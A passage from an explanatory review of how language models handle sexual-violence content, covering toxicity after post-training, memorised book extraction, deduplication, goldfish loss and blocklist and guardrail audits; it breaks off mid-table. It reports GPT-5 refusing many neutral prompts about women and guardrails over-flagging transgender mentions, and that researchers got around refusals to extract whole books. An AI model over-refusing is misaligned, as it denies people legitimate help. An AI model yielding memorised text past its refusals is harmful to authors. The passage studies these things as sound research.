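The clearest recent evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after post-training. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) used prompts that a later benchmark had sorted into toxic and non-toxic. On the non-toxic prompts, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had a toxicity rate of 20.3%, compared with 2.6% for the version trained to follow instructions. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 21.7% to 4.7%. The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but some of its figures are higher than the corresponding maximum, so they are presumably the share of prompts that led to toxic output. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) and *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) also found less toxicity after post-training.

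Post-training cut the rate by a factor of roughly five to eight in these two small models, while the base models still produced toxic text fairly readily. The trained Llama model still gave toxic output for 63% of toxic prompts, compared with 99% for the base model.

OpenAI's models show an even larger fall, with no topics about rape in GPT-4 or GPT-5. The software that sorted each model's output into topics ignored groups of fewer than 25 texts, so it could have missed a few completions. Wyer and colleagues say they also looked for this content in individual completions and found none. But even if none of the 240,000 completions from these models contained it, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80,000.

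Post-training probably explains much of the fall, but not all of it. Between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, OpenAI added reinforcement learning from human ratings, and the count dropped from 228 to 51. The earlier drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 must have another cause, because both were base models. They differed in training text, size and sampling settings. Wyer and colleagues add that OpenAI may have filtered later training data more strictly, and that its service can block output before a researcher sees it.

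GPT-4 and GPT-5 still mentioned the subject. Eight of their topics feature words such as "harassment" and "abuse", always in statements that nobody should suffer such treatment. The models evidently still had the vocabulary but used it differently, which is roughly what Jeff Wu had hoped fine-tuning would achieve.

However, GPT-5 refused 11.5% of the bare prompts about women and 0.6% of those about men, usually citing a need to avoid harmful or discriminatory text. Wyer and colleagues argue that discrimination has changed form. Their main example is that GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none about women. This example seems weak, because "Men can" naturally raises the question of whether men can get breast cancer, and the annotators found nothing demeaning in the texts they checked. The refusals are more worrying for anyone who needs help with a question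 about violence against women.

Some newer results are less reassuring. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) found that language models often sexualised or objectified Black and Haitian women in the United States when completing sentences, but did so less for Arab or European women. Later training can also undo earlier gains. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions given further training in step-by-step reasoning. On toxic prompts, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 41.9% when that training used worked examples, and to 31.4% when it used reinforcement learning. Explicit instructions to avoid toxic content barely helped the models trained on worked examples, which still scored 40.9%.

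These prompts were toxic, so the experiment doesn't show how often a reasoning model would bring up sexual violence after a neutral one. Developers' reports are little help, because the ones Kini and colleagues checked, including those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had tests of safety and bias but none of toxicity.

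## Books repeated word for word by large models

Copying is easier to measure with books than with GPT-3's completions about women. Researchers can compare a model's output with the full text, and they know that Meta and others trained models on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. Copyright lawsuits have also given them a reason to measure it carefully. Some of the novels they tested, such as Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, depict sexual violence.

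### What counts as extractable text

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition of extractable text that many later studies build on. They split a passage of training text in two and gave the model the first part. The second part is extractable if the model then writes it exactly, choosing the most probable token at every step. They used second parts of 50 tokens, longer than a typical English sentence.

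Deployed models usually pick tokens at random, so this yes-or-no test doesn't measure how often a passage would appear. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated that probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.99, the model repeats the passage in about three tries out of five (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). At 0.90 per token, it does so in about one try in 200 (0.90^50 ≈ 0.005). Even 0.90 per token would mean predicting ordinary prose extraordinarily well, so a high probability for a long passage almost always means that the model has memorised it. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one try in 1,000.

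Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having read it. To allow for this, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared training text with similar text written after the training data ended. They used Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The model completed 7.5% of the ten-token passages from its training data, but the same test would flag about 1.8% of passages the model could not have read. For 50-token passages, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A match of a few words is therefore weak evidence of copying, while a match of 50 tokens is strong.

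They also argue that text should count as extractable only if someone could obtain it in a realistic number of tries. Using a later novel by the same author as a baseline, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly repeat word for word within 100,000 tries. The least likely memorised passages would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries, which at a thousand tries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 68.5% figure may matter to a court deciding whether the model's weights contain a copy of the book, but the 12.3% figure is more relevant to the risk that a user will see the text. Even the lower figure assumes a prompt that quotes the preceding 50 tokens exactly.

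### Model size, number of copies and length of prompt

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, whose models range from 125 million to 6 billion weights and were trained on the same text. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages completed word for word by 19 percentage points, in a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. To check whether larger models were just better at predicting text, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

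The extractable share also rose steadily with the number of copies in the training data and with the length of the prompt. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of the original text and 65% when given 450. Carlini and colleagues predicted that memorisation would get worse as models grew, unless developers worked to reduce it.

Newer work also suggests that larger models memorise more. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) found that the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo 3 memorised up to 50% less program code than a larger version trained on identical data. But models of similar size can differ greatly. By the 0.1% test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B had memorised only about 6%. Even within Meta's Llama family, newer models usually memorised more of a given book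 than older ones of about the same size. Developers' choices about data and training evidently matter a good deal.

Studies of finished models can't easily separate the effect of repetition from other features of a text, such as how simple it is. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) isolated that effect by inserting book passages, biographies and court cases into a training collection, each a random number of times from zero to 256. Models with 8 billion weights memorised text from fewer copies than models with 1 billion. The same number of copies had less effect in a collection of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, because the copies made up a smaller share of the larger collection.

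Memorisation also depended on when the inserted text appeared in training. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same text was spread throughout. This fits the case of AI Dungeon, whose model reused characters' names from a small set of stories it had trained on last.

Wei and colleagues also inserted passages from popular and little-read books equally often, and the models memorised both about equally well. So a famous novel is probably at risk of being repeated mainly because the web contains so many copies and extracts of it.

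### From single passages to whole books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. Most of the models had memorised very little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. From the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it could generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, so a model with a low average may still have memorised nearly all of a particular book.

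*Beloved* was an intermediate case. Passages covering about 12.5% of the novel were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A user who pastes in several pages of a novel is therefore much more likely to get the next lines back than one who quotes a sentence. The seven largest models had memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that appear widely online.

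Widely quoted text is hard to exclude from training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It completed almost nothing except quotations, such as lines from the Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which its training data presumably included from other sources. Leaving a novel out of the training data would prevent a model from repeating most of it, but probably not its best-known passages.

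Most of these models lacked the safeguards of a commercial product. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The table gives the share of *Harry Potter* that each model produced nearly word for word, and the longest such passage from *A Game of Thrones*. Passages of fewer than 100 words did not count.

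| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* | Longest passage from *A Game of Thrones* | Did the researchers have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 1,091 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 138 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 836 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0 words | Yes |

The results are not a ranking of the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that produced the most text. They obtained almost the whole text of two of the eleven books still in copyright, both from Claude. Most of their experiments produced 10% of a book or less. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

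Post-training and guardrails had not removed the memorised text from these products. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. The researchers set out to obtain a particular book and asked repeatedly for more of it. A reader who asks for the next chapter of *A Game of Thrones* and gets a violent scene from it has requested that text.

### Copying in ordinary use

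Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied how models repeat training data when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or an explanation for a beginner. They then searched the models' answers for strings of at least 50 characters, about eight or nine words, that also appeared exactly in a ten-terabyte collection of web text.

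On average, such matches made up between 7% and 15% of each model's output. Rates were similar in records of real conversations with older models. People write common phrases too, so the researchers compared the output with human answers to some of the same tasks. In short stories and explanations, the median share was zero for humans and as high as 7.5% for some models.

Much of the matching text was commonplace, and long copies were rare. About 2.5% of the generated texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At the second rate, a service that writes a billion replies a day would copy a passage of at least 1,000 characters in about 100,000 of them. The true number is probably quite different, because many real replies are short and the models in the study date from 2024. The longest copies were mostly program code, and one was a Wikipedia article about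 black holes. Aerni and colleagues did not count sensitive text separately.

Factual writing overlapped with text on the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and the average for encyclopedia articles was over 27%. News articles about events in the training data overlapped almost twice as much as articles about later events. When writing news, models often inserted real quotations from interviews, sometimes attributing them to the wrong speaker or to no one. A user who asks for an article about sexual assault might therefore receive a survivor's actual words under someone else's name.

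Telling models not to copy existing text reduced copying on average. For the Llama models, the overlap fell from about 16% to 6%. But even then, models occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters in a row.

### A judgment, a novel and a testimony

Models are most likely to repeat sensitive text word for word when many websites carry it. A leading judgment on sexual violence may appear on a court's website, in legal databases and in commentary, and newspapers may quote its main paragraphs. Famous novels are also widely copied. A model is much less likely to repeat testimony that a survivor posted once on a forum.

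Carlini and colleagues found that models did repeat strings with only a few copies in the training data, but rarely. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested a model trained on a collection of ordinary European Portuguese web pages, using the first half of a document as the prompt. In more than 99% of samples, the model matched no more than six consecutive words of the second half. The sample was not limited to pages posted once, so the model probably repeats those even less often.

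However, the likelihood that a model will repeat a text is a poor guide to how much harm the repetition would do. A law student who asks for the leading passage of a judgment wants the exact words. Few people would object to a correctly attributed line from *Beloved* in an essay about the novel. A forum post that names a real victim may appear only once in a hundred million replies, but that one reply could irreversibly identify her to a neighbour or an employer.

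A model can also reveal names and other personal details without repeating a long passage word for word. The texts in the Hubble experiment included cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain biographical details about the people involved. When the smaller collection held 16 copies of a case, the 8-billion-weight model could identify a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt supplied most of the others. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only a name. So someone who already knows a good deal about a victim's case may be the most likely to learn her identity from a model.

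Models can also learn personal details that are repeated in different words. Wei and colleagues trained further models on paraphrases of invented biographies, and these models could still give the details. With many versions of each biography, the larger model did better when given only a name than the one trained on exact copies. If ten newspapers each describe an assault in their own words and all name the victim, a model may learn her name even though no sentence appeared twice, and a test for 50 matching tokens would not detect this.

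### Removing duplicates

Developers can reduce word-for-word repetition by deleting all but one copy of a repeated text from the training data. Unlike excluding sensitive text, this still lets the model train on the court judgment or novel.

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence, apparently from a wedding website, more than 60,000 times in C4. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on C4 and had it write 100,000 texts without a prompt. About 1.9% of its tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. For models trained on C4 with the duplicates removed, the figure was between 0.1% and 0.2%. These models predicted new text about as well as the first one, or better, and training them took less computation because there was less text.

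Finding the duplicates is harder than it sounds, because many copies differ slightly. One of Lee and colleagues' methods breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number that occur in either. A fast approximation then picks out possible duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − J^20)^450. That is over 99% for J = 0.8 but only about one in 2,300 for J = 0.5. It will usually catch two newspapers' versions of the same agency story, but not an article that quotes one paragraph of a long judgment. For that, Lee and colleagues used a separate search for identical runs of 50 tokens.

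Deduplication is especially important for news. Near-duplicates made up 13.6% of the documents in a collection of news articles, compared with 3.0% in C4, partly because many sites publish the same story. Reports of a prominent rape trial are likely to be duplicated in the same way.

The main drawback of removing duplicates is that some repetition is useful. A model may need several copies of a statute or a helpline number to reproduce it exactly. Lee and colleagues also warn that sources are often credited in the same words on many pages, so removing repeated passages could delete the credit and leave the content. A survivor's published account would then be more likely to be misattributed. They add that removing duplicates is not enough to protect private data such as medical records, which may appear only once.

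Image generators can also repeat their training data. OpenAI tested a predecessor of DALL-E 2 on 50,000 prompts and found a few hundred copied images, all of which had many near-duplicates in the training data. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and retrained the model. The new model copied no images in the same test, and human raters liked it slightly better than the original.

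### Training losses that discourage memorisation

Another approach changes what the model learns from each copy. In ordinary training, the model receives a penalty, called a loss, for every token that it fails to predict with confidence. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, left some tokens out of the calculation:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

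where Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but never practises predicting them. When it later tries to repeat the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and one wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

Small differences in the probability of each token can greatly change how often a model repeats a long passage word for word. In Hans and colleagues' example, a model that gives every token a probability of 0.999 repeats 256 tokens perfectly 77% of the time. If the probability falls to 0.95 for a third of the tokens, the figure drops to about 1%.

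Researchers tested the "goldfish loss" by training a model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With the ordinary loss, the model memorised 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four, it memorised none. In a separate, more realistic experiment, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. But the model learned more slowly because a quarter of the tokens no longer counted towards the loss, so it would need about a third more text to train on the same number of tokens.

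Skipping fewer tokens in training reduces a model's performance less. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion weights while skipping only 2% of tokens. After 128 exposures to the same books, the largest ordinary model scored above 0.95 on most passages, where 1 is a perfect match. The goldfish models, which skipped tokens, stayed below 0.4 and did about as well as the ordinary models on other tasks.

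The method works only if the training program skips the same tokens in every copy of a text. The program usually decides whether to skip a token from the words just before it, so a small difference between copies can change which tokens it skips. *Apertus* (2025), which used the method in a family of open models, found that a shift of a single token between two versions of a book could reveal in one version the tokens skipped in the other, allowing the model to memorise the whole passage. The same problem arises with judgments and testimonies that circulate in slightly different versions, so developers who use the method still need to remove near-duplicates.

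Skipping some tokens during training also offers little protection for names. If a victim's name consists of three tokens and training skips each with a probability of one in four, the chance that the model trains on the whole name is 0.75³, or about 42%. If training skips only 2% of tokens, the chance is about 94%. Wei and colleagues suggest placing sensitive data early in training so that the model forgets it, but this might also weaken knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Deleting or replacing the name before training is more direct and keeps nearly all of the account, though someone who knows the other details of the case may still recognise the victim.

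## The C4 word list: what is lost when pages are removed by vocabulary

C4's builders dropped every web page that contained even one word from a list of sexual and obscene terms. This is a much blunter method than deleting a victim's name from a judgment, which leaves the rest of the judgment in the training data. The losses are unusually easy to study because researchers can compare C4 with a version that skipped this step.

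### A search engine's word list

Researchers at Google built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), most of the archive was gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus and error messages, so they applied simple cleaning rules. For example, they discarded pages with fewer than five sentences and pages with a curly bracket, which usually indicates program code. They also removed every page containing any word on the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". Their stated reason was that offensive language, like code, was unlikely to help with the tasks they were studying, such as translation and summarisation.

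The list's compilers wanted to keep certain words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021). A broad list does little harm there, because a user can still type "sex" when the search box doesn't suggest it. In C4, the same entry removes a police page about sex offenders and a legal guide to sex discrimination.

Dodge and colleagues published the collection at three stages of cleaning. The last column divides tokens by pages.

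| Version | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| All cleaning except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

The list removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the tokens. The pages it removed averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those it kept. Long pages have more chances to include a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, and such words occur at random, a page of n words is removed with probability

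1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

If each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being on the blocklist, the chance of at least one match would be about 4% for a page of 400 words, 39% for an article of 5,000 and over 99% for a court judgment of 50,000. These figures are only illustrative, because listed words cluster by subject in real text. But judgments, memoirs and novels are often long, so a blocklist may well remove them even when they mention sex only in passing.

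The list also affected the vocabulary of T5, the model that Google trained on C4. T5's English tokens came from the cleaned text, where the word "sex" never appeared, so T5 split it into "s" and "ex".

### What the removed pages contained

Dodge and colleagues used software to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, so we can't assume the other 69% of pages were harmless, but the list clearly removed a lot besides pornography.

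They also tested whether pages that mentioned particular groups of people were more likely to disappear. Their measure was pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal))],

which is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. It was highest for words about sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed pages. Of those mentioning "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, and for "gay" the figure was 36%. Several discussed same-sex relationships, and the term "same-sex" may itself have been enough to remove them. Still, most of the pages in this small sample *were* offensive or sexual, so the list was not simply deleting discussion of gay people.

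The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The software that identified the dialects was trained on tweets and US census data, and it may have treated some slang or swearing as a sign of dialect. That would exaggerate the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold difference. A survivor who describes an assault in African American English may therefore be especially likely to have her page removed, because of both her subject and her dialect.

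Dodge and colleagues (2021) recommended against using blocklists to build datasets from the web. But the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes lists of toxic keywords and banned websites as a popular way to filter training data.

### Why a word is a poor test

A rape-crisis centre's page and a pornographic story about rape share much of their vocabulary. Both may name parts of the body, sexual acts and force. The centre explains what counts as an assault and where to get help, while the story presents the assault as exciting. A filter that checks only whether a listed word is present can't detect that difference.

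How useful a word is as evidence depends on which pages we are trying to tell apart. Suppose a term appears on 90% of pornographic pages, 60% of pages for victims of sexual violence and 1% of all other pages. Finding it multiplies by 90 the odds that a page is pornographic rather than in the third group, but multiplies by only 1.5 the odds that it is pornographic rather than for victims. The list is good at finding pages about sex, but it provides little evidence of their purpose.

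Blocklists also miss harmful text that avoids the listed words. AI Dungeon's model could continue a sexual scene in euphemisms after Latitude had blocked individual terms, and people can write that way too. Adding more words to the list would catch some of this text but would also remove more harmless pages.

### Topical and toxic text

*Towards Safer Pretraining*, by Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft, tries to classify pages by purpose instead of vocabulary. It divides text into safe, topical and toxic, across five kinds of harm. Safe text has nothing to do with the harm, topical text discusses it without promoting it, and toxic text promotes it or is harmful in itself. For sexual content, topical pages include clinical advice and lessons about consent. Toxic pages include text that presents non-consensual acts as normal, but also ordinary pornography, so the category is much broader than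 sexual violence.

Their main tool, TTP, is a detailed set of instructions and examples that OpenAI's GPT-4o uses to classify web pages. To test it, two specialists labelled 491 pages. For toxic sexual content, 89% of the pages TTP marked as toxic were toxic (its precision), and it found 87% of the toxic pages (its recall). For all kinds of toxic content, its recall was 79%, compared with 51% for Google's Perspective classifier.

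Mendu and colleagues then used TTP's labels to train HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that would be more practical for filtering billions of pages. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.88 on toxic sexual content, but on hate and violence its precision was only 0.59 and its recall 0.44. These scores measure agreement with TTP's labels, so HarmFormer may share TTP's mistakes.

Sexual violence falls between these two categories, since a news report of a rape concerns both sex and violence. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that only reported a harmful incident. Its high score for sexual content is probably due largely to pornography sites, which are easier to recognise, so it may not be as accurate on crime reports or court judgments. It also processes at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long judgment contains.

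The researchers used TTP to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer web collection. The table gives the share of pages in three of the categories.

| Collection | Toxic sexual content | Topical sexual content | Topical text on hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

C4 has less than a quarter of Common Crawl's share of toxic sexual pages, so the word list probably removed much of what it was meant to remove. But TTP still labelled 0.5% of C4 as toxic sexual content. That is about 1.8 million pages that passed the list, though TTP will have mislabelled some of them. Explicit pornography dominated this content in Common Crawl, while more of it in C4 and FineWeb was suggestive descriptions of people.

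The table also roughly shows how much topical sexual text the list removed. C4's other cleaning rules discarded many pages such as shopping pages, which raised the share of news, health and law. The share of topical text roughly doubled for each of the four other kinds of harm, but stayed at 0.5% for sexual content. If the other rules would have doubled that share too, the word list removed about half of the topical sexual pages. The percentages are rounded and the samples may differ in other ways, so the list could have removed well over or well under half.

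### When harmful pages are rare

Even an accurate filter can remove more harmless pages than harmful ones. Suppose 1% of a million pages are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 harmful pages and misses 1,000. It also removes 49,500 harmless pages, so only about 15% of the pages it removes are harmful.

In general, if r is the share of harmful pages, c the share of them that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags, then the harmful share of the removed pages is

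rc / (rc + (1 − r)f).

When r is small, reducing false alarms raises the harmful share of the removed pages far more than catching the last few harmful pages does. In the example, a perfect catch rate would raise that share from 15% to only 17%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 27%.

This is also why HarmFormer's precision of 0.92 would probably not hold on the open web. Mendu and colleagues left most of the safe pages out of its test data to balance the categories. If toxic sexual pages made up 20% of the test data, the published scores would imply false alarms on about 1.9% of the other pages. In a million pages of Common Crawl, where 2.2% of pages are toxic and sexual, HarmFormer would then remove about 19,400 toxic sexual pages and 18,700 others, a precision of about 0.51. In C4, where the share is 0.5%, precision would fall below 0.2. The 20% is a guess, and the real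 results may well be better, since ordinary web pages include fewer of the news reports that confuse the classifier.

### Filters make different mistakes

The example unrealistically treats all harmless pages as equally likely to set off a false alarm. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared how seven filters affected mentions of different people. They took five samples of about 103,000 Common Crawl pages each, identified the people named in them, and looked up their gender and origin in the public database Wikidata. They counted how many mentions each filter would remove.

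The C4 list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. These rates are for filtering single sentences. C4's rule removes the whole page, so it would remove more mentions of the same people.

Part of the gap reflects real differences in content. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and classifiers removed. The list's most frequent matches in the samples included "sex", "porn" and "nude", but also "dick", which may sometimes be a man's first name in text about named people.

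Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions, but they often disagreed about which ones. For example, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that a classifier used for the Dolma collection flagged. A developer who chooses one of these classifiers is therefore also choosing a definition of harm, perhaps without realising it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested two quality filters, which keep pages similar to a set of good examples. The filter that used pages linked from Reddit as its examples kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so flagged text made up a larger share of the collection afterwards. The filter based on Wikipedia kept about 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Quality filters evidently aren't a reliable way to remove toxic text, although some of the flagged sentences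 were no doubt harmless.

### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is a related audit of four filters for training data and three guardrails for deployed models. The filters were the C4 list, a list of slurs from the Hatebase database, the Dolma classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table gives the share of sentences each system flagged.

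| System | Type | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 list | Filter | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | Filter | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | Filter | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Filter | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The C4 list was the only training-data filter that flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. All three guardrails did the same. A model could therefore learn less about transgender people in training and then have more of its answers about them blocked. The C4 list also flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women, compared with 47.3% of those mentioning men.

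These percentages do not measure how often the filters flag ordinary text. Stranisci and colleagues describe the sample as sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. That can't be quite right, because the four filters' rates would then add up to at least 100%, and for cisgender mentions they add up to only 77%. But the sample was clearly not typical of the web, since the C4 list flagged around half of it, compared with 2–4% of mentions in the earlier benchmark.

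Selecting sentences this way can by itself create a gap between groups. Suppose the C4 list flags 50 of every 1,000 mentions of each group, while the other filters flag 50 more cisgender mentions but only 15 more transgender ones. Among all flagged sentences, the list would have flagged 50 of 100 (50%) for cisgender people and 50 of 65 (77%) for transgender people, even though it flagged both groups at the same rate overall. These figures are invented, so I would not assume that this effect explains the whole difference, but only a test on unselected text could show how large the difference is.

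The audit also had two linguistics students read 500 flagged sentences and decide whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. Practical information was the most common reason for keeping a sentence, and first-person testimony was another. The Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the students would have kept.

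The 88.5% is not a general false-alarm rate, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed. Such sentences are presumably harder to judge and more often harmless than those every system flags. The students also saw only single sentences, and a harmless sentence can come from a pornographic page.

Nor did the two students always agree. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but because both kept most of them, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

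κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The audit reports a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the sentences. Two students with only moderate agreement can show that filters flag a lot of text that some readers would keep, but other readers, including survivors, might draw the line elsewhere.

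### Can a large collection spare the pages?

Defenders of strict filters can reply that a large collection has plenty of harmless pages to spare. In the base-rate example, the filter keeps 95% of the harmless pages and cuts the harmful share from 1% to about 0.1%. C4's other cleaning rules removed about 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the word list did. C4 also uses only one month of Common Crawl, so a developer who needs more text can add other months.

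Wrongly removing pages matters less when the lost pages resemble those that remain. If a filter removes a recipe for lentil soup, the collection still has thousands of others. It also matters less when a model has already been trained on other text. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose blocklist included "zak", which usually means a bag, and "pleuritis", a lung condition that also serves as a swear word. The paper accepts such ambiguous words in the blocklist because Fietje continued the training of an existing model.

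When false alarms are concentrated in one subject, filtering more text can make up for the number of pages lost, but not for the kinds of pages that the filter consistently removes. Suppose that 2,000 of the 990,000 harmless pages inform people about sexual violence, and that the filter wrongly removes 60% of these and 4.9% of the others. The overall rate of false alarms is still 5%, but the collection has lost 1,200 of its 2,000 most relevant pages. A developer could restore the number by filtering two and a half times as much text. But the new pages would have passed the same filter, so they would still include few long court judgments and few accounts that describe an assault in plain words.

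A word list can do more damage in a language with little text. *Reflections and New Directions* reports that mC4, the multilingual version of C4, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English but only 600,000 of Javanese, or about 1,400 pages at C4's average length. If two pages in a thousand inform people about sexual violence, as in the example, the Javanese collection has about three such pages, and one badly chosen word could remove them all. The same could happen in any language to facts that appear on few pages, such as the number of a local helpline.

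The effect of these losses on a finished model depends on what it can learn from the remaining pages, which researchers have tested by training models on differently filtered text. But a developer can measure the losses before training a model. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often each word list flags text about different groups. Developers could do a similar check for sexual violence with little effort, by running the filter on a few hundred pages from crisis centres, courts and health services and counting how many it removes.

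## Experiments that train the same model on more and less toxic text

To find out how filtering changes a model, researchers have to train the same model several times and vary only the text, because counting the pages a filter removes doesn't show the effect. The experiments closest to the question of sexual violence varied the amount of toxic text, which is easy to collect and score in bulk. Most of that text is insults and hate speech, so the results may not apply to court judgments in rape cases or survivors' testimony.

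### Filters of increasing strictness

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion weights each for *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, at the time the largest published study of choices about training data. They trained some on C4 and others on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes books, court opinions and web pages. They scored each document's toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, the classifier that Gehman and colleagues had used on GPT-3's output, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 removes only the documents most likely to be abusive, while 0.3 also removes many doubtful ones. For comparison, they trained one model on C4 without its *least* toxic documents and another on C4 filtered by the original word list.

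They then tested how much toxic text each model produced and how well it recognised toxic text from other sources. Before the recognition tests, they fine-tuned every model on labelled examples, so a model pretrained on little abuse could still learn to recognise it. The table gives the results for C4. The last two columns average the relative changes over three tests of output and four of recognition.

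| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output after non-toxic openings | Change in toxic output | Change in recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
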